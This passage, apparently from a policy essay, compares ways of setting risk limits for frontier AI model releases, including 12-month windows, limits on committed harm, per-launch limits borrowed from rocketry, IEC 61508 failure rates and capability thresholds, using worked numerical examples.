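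Weapon acquisitions may also come too late for a 12-month threshold to count them. With 1,000 expected deaths per acquisition, the model in the example leads to 0.04 expected acquisitions. In the three-stage delay, a group has a weapon only at the end of the last stage, so only 2.3% of the acquisitions would come within 12 months. The chance of an acquisition in that window is about 0.09%, so the model would still pass a limit of 0.1%, even with acquisitions counted instead of deaths.

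An earlier event works much better. The table shows how many of the groups that reach each point do so within the 12-month window, assuming each stage takes a year on average.

| Event | Share within 12 months |
|---|---|
| Group masters the laboratory skills | 37% |
| Group also obtains the materials | 10% |
| Group finishes the weapon | 2.3% |

If one in ten groups that master the skills goes on to finish a weapon, a 0.1% limit on the chance of a finished weapon becomes a 1% limit on the chance of a group mastering the skills. The model in the example would help an average of 0.4 groups master them, about 0.15 of those within 12 months. The chance of at least one group doing so within 12 months is therefore roughly 14%, far above the 1% limit.

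If a threshold uses an early event, most of the people it counts will never hurt anyone. A virology student and a terrorist may learn the same technique from the same model, which is why the rewritten threshold specifies a group planning an attack. That condition is hard to verify, and the company can lower its estimate by defining "planning" or "masters" more narrowly. A regulator could reduce the problem by writing the definition itself and basing it on a laboratory task that an outside expert can judge.

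### A limit on each decision

American rocket regulations limit the risk of each launch, regardless of how many launches there are. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, each launch may expose the most endangered member of the public to a risk of at most one in a million, and the most endangered person working on the launch to a risk of at most one in 100,000. A launch is a natural unit because someone must decide to go ahead, and that decision is hard to reverse.

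Releasing an AI model is similar, especially when the company publishes it for anyone to download. A limit on the decision to publish can include all later misuse of the model, which a limit on one year's committed harm would leave out. The limit on publishing also applies while the company can still decide not to publish.

However, a limit per decision, like a limit per model, lets total risk grow with the number of releases. A company could make this worse by splitting an improvement into several small releases. If it compared each version only with the previous one, ten upgrades that each added 0.9 expected deaths would all pass, although together they would add nine. Measuring every release against the same fixed baseline would prevent this, as would a yearly limit on the whole company's total.

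IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets one of two kinds of limit, depending on how often a safety system has to act. If the system has to act no more than once a year, the standard limits the probability that it fails when needed. If it has to act more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. These details come from the same forum post, whose author used a language model for some of the research.

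| Safety level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.088 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 0.0088 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00088 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.000088 |

The last column multiplies the hourly limit by the 8,760 hours in a year. For a system that acts once a year, this yearly limit is nearly the same as the limit per demand. A system that acts 100 times a year could meet the first level's limit per demand and still fail ten times a year, so a limit per unit of time makes more sense for it. Frontier AI companies release models more than once a year, which is a reason to combine a limit per decision with a yearly one.

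A closer equivalent of a demand in AI is a dangerous request that a safeguard has to block. A limit on the chance of failure per demand is useful for specifying a filter, but it can't replace a limit on harm, because the attacker decides how many requests to make. If a filter misses one request in 100 and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

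### Capability thresholds without a window

A capability threshold doesn't require a forecast of when an attack will happen, which makes it the most practical design before a release. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. They also warn that if companies set these thresholds without estimating risk, they may unknowingly accept more danger from one capability than from another.

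The time window still affects where the company sets the threshold, and the effect can be large. Suppose each extra percentage point of novices who can complete a laboratory task leads to two more expected deaths, after the three-stage delay. A limit of one expected death puts the threshold at an increase of half a percentage point. If the company counts only deaths within 12 months, the same limit puts the threshold at about 21 points. The model in the example raises the share by 20 points, so it would pass the 12-month threshold even though it leads to 40 expected deaths.

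Two companies could therefore use the same laboratory task and the same limit on deaths but set thresholds that differ by a factor of more than 40. A reader who saw only the published thresholds could not tell that the time window caused the difference.

A low threshold may be impossible to test. If 5% of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need about 31,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5.5%. It would need fewer than 50 in each group to detect a rise to 25%. The trial by Hong and colleagues, with 77 people in one group and 76 in the other, could have detected the larger effect but had practically no chance of detecting the smaller one.

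This is probably the most serious objection to relying on capability thresholds alone, because it may tempt companies to set thresholds at levels they can test rather than levels that keep risk low. A company can partly address it by treating an inconclusive result as a reason for stronger safeguards. It could also combine cheaper evidence, such as written tests and expert reviews, though each is further from what an attacker would have to do.

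### How the designs compare

The table's entries are judgements, and they assume that a company applies each design honestly, except where the fourth column describes how it might cheat.

| Design | Counts slow harm? | Can a company estimate it? | Easiest way to manipulate it | Comparable across risks? | Useful before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month window | Hardly any | Well for fast harm; poorly for slow | Count a delayed attack as a prevented one | No | Only for fast harm |
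| One longer window | Most, if misuse starts early | With difficulty, since it covers later use of every kind | Assume early withdrawal or better defences | Partly | Yes |
| A window for each risk | Yes, if the windows are long enough | Needs the length of typical delays | Put a risk in a category with a short window | Yes, if each window includes a similar share | Yes |
| Committed harm | Yes | Needs the chance of eventual success, but little about timing | Assume that most attempts will fail | Yes | Yes, if the model can be withdrawn |
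| Earlier event | Only if the event is early enough | Often more easily than deaths | Define the event narrowly | Only after conversion into harm | Yes |
| Per decision | Yes, with a long follow-up | As for committed harm, plus all later use | Split one release into several | Yes | Yes, especially for published models |
| Capability threshold | Only through the estimate used to set its level | Large effects, yes; small ones, no | Choose tests the model will fail | No, unless risk estimates set the levels | Yes |

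A company can combine several of these. For example, it could set a limit on committed harm, use that limit to choose a capability threshold, and test each new model against the threshold before release.

### Keeping 12 months for fast harm

There is a good case for keeping the 12-month window for risks such as ransomware. Most of the harm comes soon after the misuse, so the window misses little. The company can also check its forecasts fairly quickly. If it expects 1.2 serious incidents in a year and five occur, the forecast was almost certainly too low, since a correct forecast would give five or more less than 1% of the time if incidents are independent. The company can then correct its method before the next release.

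A second year of follow-up would include most of the cyber harm that still falls outside the window. About 6% of intrusions go undetected for more than a year, so if the harm came only when an intrusion was detected, the longer follow-up would include the harm from at least 94% of intrusions. The company would still be judging only one year of use.

Separate rules for fast and slow harm bring back the argument about which risks belong in which group. The company could avoid that argument by calculating both figures for every risk. In the example, the two figures are the same for the cyber risk but differ by a factor of 43 for the biological risk. The gap shows which risks are slow, so no one has to classify them in advance.

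If the 12-month limit and the limit on total harm were both set at one expected death, the 12-month limit would never block a model that the total limit allowed, because harm within 12 months is part of the total. The 12-month limit would matter only if the company accepted more harm in total than in the first year. For instance, if the limits were 1 expected death within 12 months and 6.7 in total, the cyber risk would exceed the 12-month limit and the biological risk would exceed the total limit.

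Even then, a company should not treat accurate 12-month forecasts as evidence that its longer ones are right. Several years of accurate ransomware forecasts would show that it understands ransomware, but would provide very little evidence about whether its figure of 40 deaths should have been 4 or 400.
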